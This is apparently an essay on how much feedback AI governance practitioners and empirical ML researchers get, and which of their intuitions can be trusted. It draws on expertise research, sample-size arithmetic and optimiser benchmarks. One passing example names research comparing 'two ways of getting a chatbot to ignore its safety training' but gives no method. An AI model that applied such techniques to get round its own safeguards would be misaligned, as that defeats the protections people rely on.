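# Feedback in AI governance work and in empirical machine learning research, and which governance intuitions can be trusted

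## What feedback must supply before intuition can be trusted

AI governance practitioners shape the rules under which people build and use artificial intelligence. They work in governments, think tanks, advocacy groups, standards bodies and the policy teams of companies. Empirical machine learning (ML) researchers learn about AI systems mainly by training, altering and testing them. Someone who wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI may take up either career, and both depend on judgment. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, a job advertisement from an AI governance research organisation, calls excellent judgment "the heart of the role".

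People improve their judgment through feedback, by seeing the result of one judgment and adjusting the next. After enough rounds, some of that judgment becomes intuition, which comes quickly from recognising a pattern, without explicit reasoning. How far anyone should trust an intuition depends on the results that shaped it, and these differ greatly between the two careers. An ML researcher can often see how an experiment came out within hours or days. A governance practitioner may wait years for the outcome of a policy and can never observe what would have happened without it, although staff reactions, revised drafts and agency replies arrive much sooner.

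### A week in each career

*A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes Nickelson's year in the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, under a programme that places technologists in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing or a markup (a session in which members amend and vote on bills) almost every week. For each one the senator planned to attend, the staff spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, reviewed the senator's record, condensed this into a few pages, and then wrote questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. Nickelson also drafted bills with offices of both parties, wrote oversight letters and questioned lobbyists. News regularly disrupted her plans. After a flood hit New Mexico, for example, she spent part of a morning rewriting hearing questions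 while brushing her teeth.

A week like that requires many judgments: which facts to include in a memo of a few pages, which witness will serve the senator's side best, and which question will get a real answer in the time available. Staff also have to judge whether the lobbyist's technical story holds up, which office in the other party might join a bill, and whether this morning's news matters enough to drop everything else. Other judgments concern slower work. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, draws on policy research at OpenAI and elsewhere to describe projects that usually take months and sometimes years, and warns that a paper published in February may be less useful than the same paper in January. A more basic judgment is whether the policy is good. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy in the US government* cautions that people who helped enact a policy can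 find it hard to know whether it was beneficial.

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes a good day for one researcher in 2026. The researcher jots down an idea, turns it into a concrete experiment and hands it to an AI agent, which runs the whole experiment on a rented processor. A short while later the researcher has a report to read and edit, and usually a new idea to start on. Several of these loops run in parallel. *What is it like doing AI safety work* records an older routine, in which a researcher read papers in the morning, sat through meetings and then perhaps coded for a few hours. Agents now do much of the coding, and researchers spend more of the day choosing what to run and reviewing the results.

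The researcher judges which idea is worth testing, which version of the experiment to run first and whether the agent's report hides a serious mistake. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* adds diagnosing why something fails, predicting which quick fix will work and picking the right evaluation metric. Some judgments take longer to check. *How I think about my research process* opens with the question of when to commit further to a line of work and when to change direction, which no single run can answer.

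### How two opposed traditions came to agree

Psychologists long disagreed about how much to trust experts' intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, leading figures from opposite sides, reported on several years of trying to work out exactly where they disagreed.

Gary Klein belonged to the tradition of naturalistic decision making, which studies experts at work and grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. When Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, they found that the commanders usually came up with only one option, rather than weighing two as the researchers had expected.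 The commanders recognised the kind of situation, imagined the obvious response playing out, repaired it if they saw a flaw, and moved to another option only if the repair failed. Similarly, nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests turned positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers recovered the cues by interviewing the nurses about specific cases, and found that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

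Daniel Kahneman came from the study of heuristics and biases, meaning mental shortcuts and the errors they produce. The field's founding document is Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate almost every time, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses, then tested each model against its clinician on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate, because it gives the same answer whenever it is given the same case, while people's answers vary from one occasion to another.

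Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but agreed most of the time. They wrote that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional, with Kahneman enjoying seeing overconfident pseudo-experts deflated and Klein enjoying stories of formal procedures going wrong. The evidence on both sides was sound, but it came from different kinds of work. Shanteau (1992) had already explained the disagreement this way in *Competence in experts*. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in static domains, such as physicists, and each group had generalised from its own sample.

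### Valid cues, and a chance to learn them

The agreement rests on Simon's account of intuition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. On this view intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and a nurse recognizes that an infant is ill in the same way that anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired. Kahneman and Klein draw two conditions for trusting intuition from this account.

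One condition is that the environment must have validity, meaning that the cues a person can see are reliably related to the outcome they are judging. The expert need not be able to name the cues. A burning building very probably shows early signs before it collapses. There are no such public signs of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price.

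The other condition is that the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. Kahneman and Klein take this to mean prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding obeys ordinary physics, but the firefighters who enter have never had the chance to learn how such a fire behaves. Someone who guesses coin flips gets instant and perfect feedback, but there is nothing to learn. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat feedback and predictability as separate limits on expertise. Even when both conditions hold, they do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet for years they put too much weight on how a player looked.

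The best-known failure of validity is in long-term political forecasting. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is, to a good approximation, a zero-validity task. This conclusion covers forecasts of large events years ahead. It leaves open whether a Senate staffer can predict which question a witness will struggle to answer at a hearing that week.

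### Why confidence is no evidence of accuracy

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling remained just as strong. He named this the illusion of validity.

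Confidence depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, and information can be consistent because it all comes from one weak source. Five memos that repeat the same rumour, for example, agree perfectly. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however poorly grounded it is. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition is recognition built on a thousand cases or a guess from a mental shortcut, because both come to mind as a single ready answer.

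Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. In one study, when meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. They forecast every day and learn within 24 hours whether they were right, using the same definition of rain each time. Their confidence is informative because they have had to correct it against results over years. A listener cannot tell whether a stranger's "90 percent" is as reliable without asking how the stranger learned to make such predictions.

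### Validity is not certainty

A valid environment need not be predictable, and good judgment in one doesn't always pay off. A poker player who bets everything on a hand that wins four times in five will go broke one time in five, but the bet is right even when it loses. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity game because the cues available to a skilled player separate good bets from bad ones, and players can get better at reading those cues even though no single bet is safe. They say the same of warfare.

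Luck makes each result less informative. A losing hand is poor evidence of a bad decision, so a player needs many hands to learn from. One can estimate how many from how often luck makes a good decision lose or a bad one win.

Klein and Kahneman still disagree about the wide range of decisions whose validity falls between that of poker and that of coin flips. Klein told McKinsey that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have far more of it than picking stocks, so executives' intuitions are worth hearing and then testing. Kahneman was warier of intuition when a problem is unique or nearly so, because an executive entering a new market, unlike a surgeon, has not done the same thing many times before. Whether to trust an intuition depends largely on how similar the new case is to earlier ones, and the person who has to judge that is the one whose intuition is in question.

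### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be plentiful and clear but misleading. The medical writer Lewis Thomas told of a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and he did this on the ward before announcing who would fall ill. The patients he named did fall ill, because he was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his unwashed hands.

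The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce a distinction that he later refined with two colleagues. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines kind environments as those with accurate and abundant feedback that ties outcomes to the right actions or judgments. In wicked environments, the feedback is poor, misleading or absent. Each prediction in the physician's long run of confirmed predictions strengthened a false belief. Patients he suspected but did not touch, and patients he touched without suspecting anything, could have exposed it, but his method produced few of either.

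Hogarth and colleagues generalise the point by separating the learning setting, where a person gathers experience, from the target setting, where the person applies it. In their running example, a personnel manager has learned from past applicants how well a test predicts job performance and must now use the test on new applicants. The two settings can match or fail to match in six ways.

| Case | How the settings compare | The manager's situation |
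|---|---|---|
| A, kind | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B, kind | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C, wicked | Experience omits part of the target | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done |
| D, wicked | The target is only part of what experience covered | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed |
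| E, wicked | They overlap, with systematic differences | New hires get excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test |
| F, wicked | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the work |

With enough random error, a manager in Case B may predict worse than a manager in Case C. But random error tends to average out as cases accumulate. The gap in Case C is systematic, so a manager who hires a thousand more high scorers still learns nothing about low scorers. Case C also shows how Hogarth's idea differs from validity, because the test may be an excellent cue even though the manager has no way to find out how good it is.

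People rarely allow for such gaps. They tend to assume that the future setting will match the past one, partly because that is easy and partly because even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them. Often their own choices create the gap. A manager who tries a new process and drops it after a bad first result will never see the later results that might have changed that decision. Larrick and Feiler describe retailers who sell out of a product and so learn that demand exceeded their stock, but not by how much. Over time they underestimate demand, even with training and financial incentives for accuracy.

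Change over time usually makes intuition less reliable, though Hogarth and colleagues make an exception when experience includes the pattern of change, as it does with the seasons. They also have evidence that much of the error in people's intuitions comes from the environment in which they learn. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes one after another, the participants gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong.

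### Task features and fractionated expertise

Shanteau approached the same problem by comparing professions. He judged from the evidence that real expertise existed among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The experienced professionals who performed poorly, in his view, were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

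Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the groups. Experts do well when they judge things that stay the same, when they judge objects rather than people's behaviour, and when they agree about what they are looking at. They also do better when problems are fairly predictable, recur and can be broken into parts, and when they have feedback and an objective analysis to check against. It also helps if decision aids are common and people in the field expect some errors. Experts do poorly under the opposite conditions, such as when they judge changeable human behaviour or unique cases, rely on subjective analysis or get no feedback. The task is one of five components in Shanteau's theory, along with domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, so a favourable task alone does not make someone an expert.

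Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a professional has real skill at some tasks and none at others, often without noticing. They believe it is the norm. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts can be skilled at valuing a company but have no skill at predicting whether its shares will rise.

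Careful people can classify the same profession in opposite ways and both be right, because each profession contains many tasks. Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) takes its conditions for expert judgment from Shanteau and from Kahneman and Klein, yet it names intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields where important tasks may meet those conditions.

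Feedback on one kind of judgment can make people overconfident in another. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgments about a conflict but almost none on long-term ones, and may carry the confidence earned on the first over to the second. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Structural engineers, for instance, know when to call in a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn where their competence ends through standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Without these, neither professionals nor their clients can easily tell where it ends.

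Because skill is specific to tasks, a job title or a long career cannot settle whether to trust an intuition. A better test is to ask what result would have corrected a particular judgment if it had been wrong. The typhoid physician needed to see what happened to a suspected patient whose tongue he had not touched, and the personnel manager needs to see the career of an applicant the company turned away. The same question applies to a Senate staffer who picks a witness and a researcher who picks a metric. A proper answer names a result that could have gone the other way, when it would have arrived, and whether the person would have seen it.

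## How to measure a feedback loop and count the results a skill needs

Two judgments may both get results that could correct them, yet people may learn far more from the results of one than from those of the other. Comparing them requires measuring each as a single recurring judgment. Being "good at preparing hearings" involves too many judgments to measure this way, but a prediction that a witness will answer a particular question directly is narrow enough, because the staffer who drafts the question can write the prediction down and check it against the transcript.

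Six measures then describe the loop. The last column gives invented entries for the hearing question.

| Measure | What to record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from the judgment until the person sees the result | Three days |
| Independent results a year | Results left after merging those that share a cause | 30, counting each hearing once |
| Label noise | How often the recorded result misjudges the judgment | Two readers of the transcript disagree about 18 percent of answers |
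| Confounding | Other causes that affect the result | The witness saw the question in advance |
| Selection | Results that never appear | Questions that the senator cut |
| Stability | How long the same cues keep the same meaning | Until the committee's chair changes |

A feedback loop can look good on five of these but fail on the sixth. More data fixes some of the failures and makes others worse.

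### Delay

Delayed feedback slows learning, but the larger danger is that people match a result to the wrong decision. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a plant manager who tries to raise output by dividing workers' time among three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. They kept the problem easy. A single split was best throughout, and the manager saw output accurately and had 240 periods to find it.

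They gave the job to four kinds of learner. The simplest did more of whatever had coincided with high output. The most sophisticated started with the correct form of the equation relating the workers' time to output and only had to estimate its coefficients. Without delays, the four learners' average final output ranged from 94 to nearly 100 percent of the best possible. A manager who picked a split at random and never changed it would average 74.5 percent.

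The modellers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still treated the effect as immediate. As the delay grew, all four learners came to do worse than the random manager. The sophisticated learners did better than the crude ones, but they too credited current output to the current split when much of it came from earlier splits. By the end of many runs, the learner had settled on a poor split and stopped looking for a better one.

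The idea came from fieldwork in a manufacturing company, where managers pressed people to work harder when output was too low. Output rose immediately because workers skipped maintenance, and the breakdowns came later. The managers concluded that pressure worked and that their workers were lazy.

Most of the harm in the simulations came from misjudging the delay. In 3,000 further runs with varied settings, each additional period of error lowered output by between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points of the best possible output, depending on the learner. Once the modellers allowed for that error, the length of the delay had no consistent effect. Sterman, Rahmandad and Repenning (2009), in *Effects of feedback delay on learning*, likewise report that all their learners reliably found the best solution when delays were absent or short, and when the learners assessed them correctly. None of the simulated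 managers in the earlier model could question their belief about the delay, though a real manager might. The model therefore shows the effect of a fixed mistake but doesn't estimate how often people make it.

Experiments suggest that people do have trouble learning from delayed results. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, participants ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays drew both ordinary participants and experienced managers towards strategies that produced quick results, even when slower ones were better. The managers also trusted their prior beliefs more, and did worse than the ordinary participants when the task did not fit those beliefs. A similar experiment, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, found that random noise in the results hurt learning only when delays were short. Presumably, people learned so little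 with long delays that noise could do little further harm. Someone whose results are both late and noisy may therefore gain little from reducing the noise unless they also shorten the delay.

### The number of independent results

Suppose the staffer's predictions about witnesses are right 60 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent. A short record cannot show that the staffer is better than a guesser, because a guesser often gets six out of ten right.

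Over n predictions, a guesser's share of hits varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. By the usual convention, a record beats chance if guessing would produce a departure that large, in either direction, no more than 5 percent of the time. That puts the bar 1.96 standard deviations above one half. The skilled staffer's share varies too, around the true hit rate p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p))/√n. For the staffer to clear the bar 80 percent of the time, p must lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above it. The distance from one half to p is the sum of these two stretches, and solving for n gives

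n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))]² / (p−0.5)²

*Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, derives the general sample-size formula for checking whether a factory's share of defective products meets a target. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for small samples.

For a hit rate of 60 percent, n is about 194, and the staffer would need at least 111 hits. The table shows how long it would take to get that many results at three rates of feedback, which are illustrative and not measurements of either career.

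| True hit rate | Results needed | At ten a week | At five a week | At two a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 19 weeks | 39 weeks | 97 years |
| 65% | 85 | 9 weeks | 17 weeks | 43 years |
| 70% | 47 | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 24 years |

So a person with a modest edge could demonstrate it in four to five months at ten results a week, or in nine months at five a week, but at two a year, a career would be too short. In any field, someone who is right 55 percent of the time needs about 780 results, four times as many as someone who is right 60 percent of the time.

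Even after the required 194 results, one in five people with a true hit rate of 60 percent would miss the bar, and about one guesser in forty would clear it. Among 400 guessers, about ten would look skilled.

The comparison with 50 percent also holds only when guessing would be right half the time. If witnesses answer directly in 70 percent of cases, a staffer who always predicts a direct answer is right 70 percent of the time without knowing anything about witnesses. Accuracy should then be compared with 70 percent, and distinguishing a true accuracy of 80 percent from 70 percent takes about 153 results.

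Most people will overcount their results, because the formula applies only to independent ones. A researcher who repeats an experiment ten times within one project uses the same code, data and idea, so a bug in the code can make all ten runs wrong. A standard correction treats m results with an average correlation of r as m / (1 + (m−1)r) independent results. At a correlation of 0.5, ten runs count as 1.8 independent results, and a thousand runs count as fewer than two.

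### Label noise

Some results are wrong labels for the judgments behind them. A poker player gets one when a good bet loses, and the staffer gets one when a colleague misreads an evasive answer as direct.

If a share e of labels flips at random, a true hit rate of p appears as p(1−e) + (1−p)e. With p at 60 percent and e at 0.3, the staffer appears to be right 54 percent of the time. The edge over chance is multiplied by (1−2e), so it shrinks from 10 points to 4. The number of results needed varies inversely with the square of the edge, so it rises from 194 to about 1,220. Collecting that many takes more than two years at ten results a week and about 600 years at two a year.

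The number of results needed grows slowly at first and then very fast as the error rate rises. The same staffer needs about 304 results if one label in ten is wrong, about 540 if two in ten are, and about 4,900 if four in ten are. At five in ten, the labels carry no information. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that machine learning algorithms need more data by the same factor, 1/(1−2e)², when random errors corrupt a fraction e of their training labels. The algorithm in that proof uses an upper bound on the error rate, so the estimate of the data it needs may be too large but not too small. People can likewise use the highest error rate they find plausible.

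Two readers who label the same results separately can give a rough estimate of e. If each errs independently at rate e, they will disagree in a share 2e(1−e) of cases, so the 18 percent disagreement in the hearing example suggests an error rate of about 10 percent. This estimate covers only misreading, not luck or mistakes that both readers share.

### Results that flatter the judge

Collecting more results averages out random errors, but not a confounder that favours one side. Suppose a staffer with no skill is right half the time, and some outside cause makes one in five of their misses look like a hit. Their record will show a 60 percent success rate. After 194 results they have an 80 percent chance of passing as skilled, and after 1,000 they are nearly certain to.

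In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people have so much confidence in judgments that research had shown to be poor. (Hogarth is the psychologist who later described wicked environments.) They looked at tasks in which people act on a judgment and then use the outcome to decide how good it was. In many such tasks, such as hiring, people see outcomes only for the cases they accept.

Even among the people a company hires, much of the success may have nothing to do with the hiring manager's judgment. If 80 percent of applicants would do the job well, a manager who chose by coin toss would see 80 percent of hires succeed. If training then made half of the others succeed, the figure would rise to 90 percent. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) describes a formal model, built by Einhorn and Hogarth, that combined the validity of the judgment with the share of good applicants, the share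 hired and the effect of being hired. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

*Living and Learning*, which reports two experiments with a recruitment task, argues that people cannot correct for the missing results. Their beliefs follow the cases they have seen, and they fail to adjust for how those cases were selected, even when they did the selecting themselves. *Why dont they learn* adds that managers probably count each rejection as a correct decision. If so, every rejected applicant adds an imaginary success to the manager's record.

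Results can be confounded even when none are missing, as in Einhorn and Hogarth's example of a waiter. He believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. He could find out by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this dilemma would choose to learn.

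### Options dropped after early bad luck

Selection also happens over time, when people decide whether to try something again. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses restaurants as an example. People who have an unusually good meal at an ordinary restaurant go back and correct their overestimate, but those who have an unusually bad meal there stay away and continue to underestimate it.

Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that this alone biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, which are the most likely to look worse at first than they are. A person or an organisation can thus appear to dislike risk without actually disliking it. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, because a single bad result weighs less, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad. In the simulations of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised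 prevention against adverse bias*, the learners who got stuck with a safe but inferior option were those who gave recent results a lot of weight or nearly always chose their current favourite.

The bias can appear even if the learner never abandons an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, or only once more if it is negative. The learner then takes a simple average of all the results.

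Suppose the first two tries average +1. They add up to 2, and the next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two tries average −1, only one more follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. More tries follow a lucky start, so they dilute it more than an unlucky one. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with a negative opinion of an option that is neither good nor bad.

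These learners reasoned correctly about the results they had. Denrell shows that even ideal Bayesian learners, who give small samples their proper weight, mostly end up underestimating the option when a better first impression leads to more trials. Their errors cancel out across the group because the minority who overestimate it are off by more. The bias disappears if the learner fixes the number of trials in advance, though this wastes effort on options that were plainly bad from the start. Denrell also cites experimental evidence that people behave as the theory predicts, and a study of executives' risk-taking.

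When recording selection, it helps to list the options that someone gave up after one or two attempts. An advocate who wrote once to a committee office, got no answer and never wrote again has very little evidence about that office but may still have a firm opinion of it.

### Stability

Results count towards the same skill only while the cues keep their meaning. If a judgment gets two results a year and conditions change every four years, only eight results can be counted together. A record of eight must be perfect to beat chance at the 5 percent level, and someone whose true accuracy is 90 percent would get all eight right just 43 percent of the time. Even an excellent skill would therefore probably not show in the record before the next change.

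People also notice more readily when an option gets worse than when it gets better. In an experiment reported in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, the value of an option rose for some participants and fell for others. Participants who saw only the results of the options they chose picked the better option in the second period 67 percent of the time when the value had fallen, but 44 percent of the time when it had risen. This gap is consistent with early abandonment, since people who have stopped choosing an option cannot see it improve. Showing participants the results of every option narrowed the gap, to 64 against 52 percent, but did not close it.

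### Proving a skill and acquiring one

The figure of 194 is the number of results needed to show that someone has a skill, but acquiring the skill may take far fewer. A new staffer can learn from a colleague in an afternoon that witnesses with a pending lawsuit avoid certain questions, and predict better the next morning. Showing that the staffer had improved would still take months or decades. People can also see many results without acquiring the skill, like the retailers who had plenty of sales figures and kept underestimating demand. A count of results therefore shows how soon someone could check an intuition against its record, but how soon the intuition forms also depends on what each result contains.

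The formula treats every result as a yes or no, but most real results contain more information. A researcher whose experiment fails may see at which step and on which examples performance collapsed, and may be able to rule out several explanations at once. *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* reviews education research and reports that detailed feedback has the strongest effects on learning, while being told only whether an answer is correct has the weakest. The size of the benefit is less certain. *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, a meta-analysis of such research, found larger effects in journal articles than in dissertations and suggests that studies with low or negative effects are less likely to be published. Most of this research also concerns people whose teachers know the right answer and can explain an error, whereas a failed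 experiment or an unanswered letter comes with no such explanation.

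## What experiments teach an ML researcher, and how good the resulting intuition is

"Research taste" is ML researchers' term for their judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It covers decisions that get very different feedback, although researchers often speak of it as a single gift. Tactical taste is good judgment about the next step, such as what a strange curve means or which experiment would settle a question. Strategic taste is good judgment about what to work on for months or years. Researchers get many chances to correct their tactical taste but very few to correct their strategic taste.

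### The six measures at four levels

The table applies the six measures to decisions at four levels. The delays and counts are rough estimates for one full-time researcher.

| Judgment | Delay | Independent results a year | Label noise | Confounding | Selection | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, reading a plot | Minutes to hours | Hundreds | Low | A second change made at the same time | Bugs that nobody noticed | Years |
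| Designing an experiment | Hours to days | Dozens | Moderate, from random variation between runs | Uneven tuning | Experiments that nobody ran | Until models or scale change |
| Choosing a project | Months | A few | High, because good ideas can fail in execution | Skill, computing power, timing | Ideas turned down | A model generation or two |
| Choosing a research direction | Years | Less than one | Very high | Funding, fashion, other people's work | Directions given up | May change before the result arrives |

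Suppose a researcher sees the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rise sharply. They guess that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) is too high, lower it and rerun the job. Within minutes they can see whether the loss still spikes. They changed one thing, can change it back, and will probably see the same pattern again within weeks. These are excellent conditions for building intuition. Researchers get less feedback on bugs that produce plausible numbers, because people seldom investigate a result that looks right and so seldom learn that broken code produced it.

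Experiments take hours or days, but counting them overstates how much they teach. Suppose a researcher runs 500 a year, 50 in each of ten lines of work. If results within a line have an average correlation of 0.3, because they share code, data and assumptions, each line is equivalent to about three independent results and the year to about 32. With a correlation of 0.1, the year is equivalent to about 85. Someone who picks the better of two experiments 65 percent of the time needs 85 independent results to show that they do better than chance, which would take between one and three years.

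Projects give feedback much more slowly. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), observes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. At four results a year, a researcher who picks the better project 65 percent of the time would need about 21 years to show that they do better than chance. At 60 percent, they would need about 48 years.

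Each of those few results is also hard to interpret. A project can fail because the idea was bad, but also because of a bug, too little computing power or an impatient researcher. And researchers never test most of their judgments about projects. Olah estimates that people who put effort into brainstorming have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. He suggests watching for other people to publish the untried ideas. This can be uncomfortable, but the researcher learns how an idea turned out without having to try it.

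It takes years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and a researcher can pursue only a handful in a career. That is too few to show that someone is good at choosing them.

### Why fast results still mislead

Two training runs of a neural network that differ only in their random seed end with different scores, because the seed typically sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this effect in *TasteVal*, a test of how well people and AI models choose experiments, by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Even someone who knew an experiment's true average score would have missed the score of a single run by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. That is a lower bound on prediction error for these tasks, which the researchers designed to have little noise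 in the scoring.

A fifth of a step matters because researchers compare many runs and keep the best. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, with one run each. The best of the 20 will on average look 0.9 points better than it is. To detect a real improvement of half a point 80 percent of the time, the researcher would need about 16 runs with the change and 16 without it. That is easy when a run takes ten minutes, but most people do only one run when it takes a week on expensive hardware.

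Running more seeds does not fix an unfair comparison. The clearest recent example comes from work on optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a network's weights. Most developers of large language models have used AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, usually reporting that they reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and in one case 3 times.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested ten of the alternatives against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Many earlier comparisons had taken AdamW's settings from a standard recipe. Changing just one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights). Much of the reported gain had therefore come from giving the new optimisers better settings than AdamW. Using the same settings for both would also have been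 unfair, because even similar optimisers can need very different ones. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned all the optimisers carefully and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank as the models grew, from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Companies train far larger models, so a researcher who learns from small ones is applying the lesson in a different setting. More experiments at 100 million parameters would only make the researcher more confident in a figure that is wrong for larger models.

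Comparing optimisers partway through training could also mislead researchers. The optimisers' loss curves could cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end, so an optimiser that was ahead halfway through could finish behind.

Even careful re-tests can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested models of 124 to 720 million parameters and ranked two relatives of AdamW above Muon, one of the strongest optimisers in Wen, Hall and colleagues' study. They trace most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. The most thorough tests in *Benchmarking Optimizers* used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), while theirs used at least 400,000. A researcher who had worked for a year with either the smaller or the larger batches could have formed a firm intuition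 about the best optimiser that was correct for their own experiments but didn't hold at the other batch size.

Papers over-represent successes, so reading hundreds a year doesn't fully make up for a researcher's shortage of personal results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) quotes a reviewer who remarked that if the proposed method didn't work, "a paper might not even exist". Suppose 100 teams each try an idea and ten of the ideas help. Tests detect eight of those ten, and lucky seeds or weak baselines make nine of the other 90 look good. If only the apparent successes are published, readers see 17, of which fewer than half are real. Like the personnel manager who never sees how low scorers would have done, they learn nothing about the other 83 ideas.

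### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this part of taste directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. (Kaiyue Wen, who led the optimiser study, is a different researcher.) They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better on most of the benchmarks used, of which there were at least three. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so that they were tested under the same conditions.

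For the human test, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, which covered long contexts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. The experts had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68 percent had published on the topic they were judging. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. A competing AI system combined a paper search tool with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 6,000 earlier pairs.

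The last column of the table gives a 95 percent margin of error, which for a share p of 45 pairs is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/45).

| Who predicted | Right out of 45 | Share right | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 64% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 46% to 74% |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

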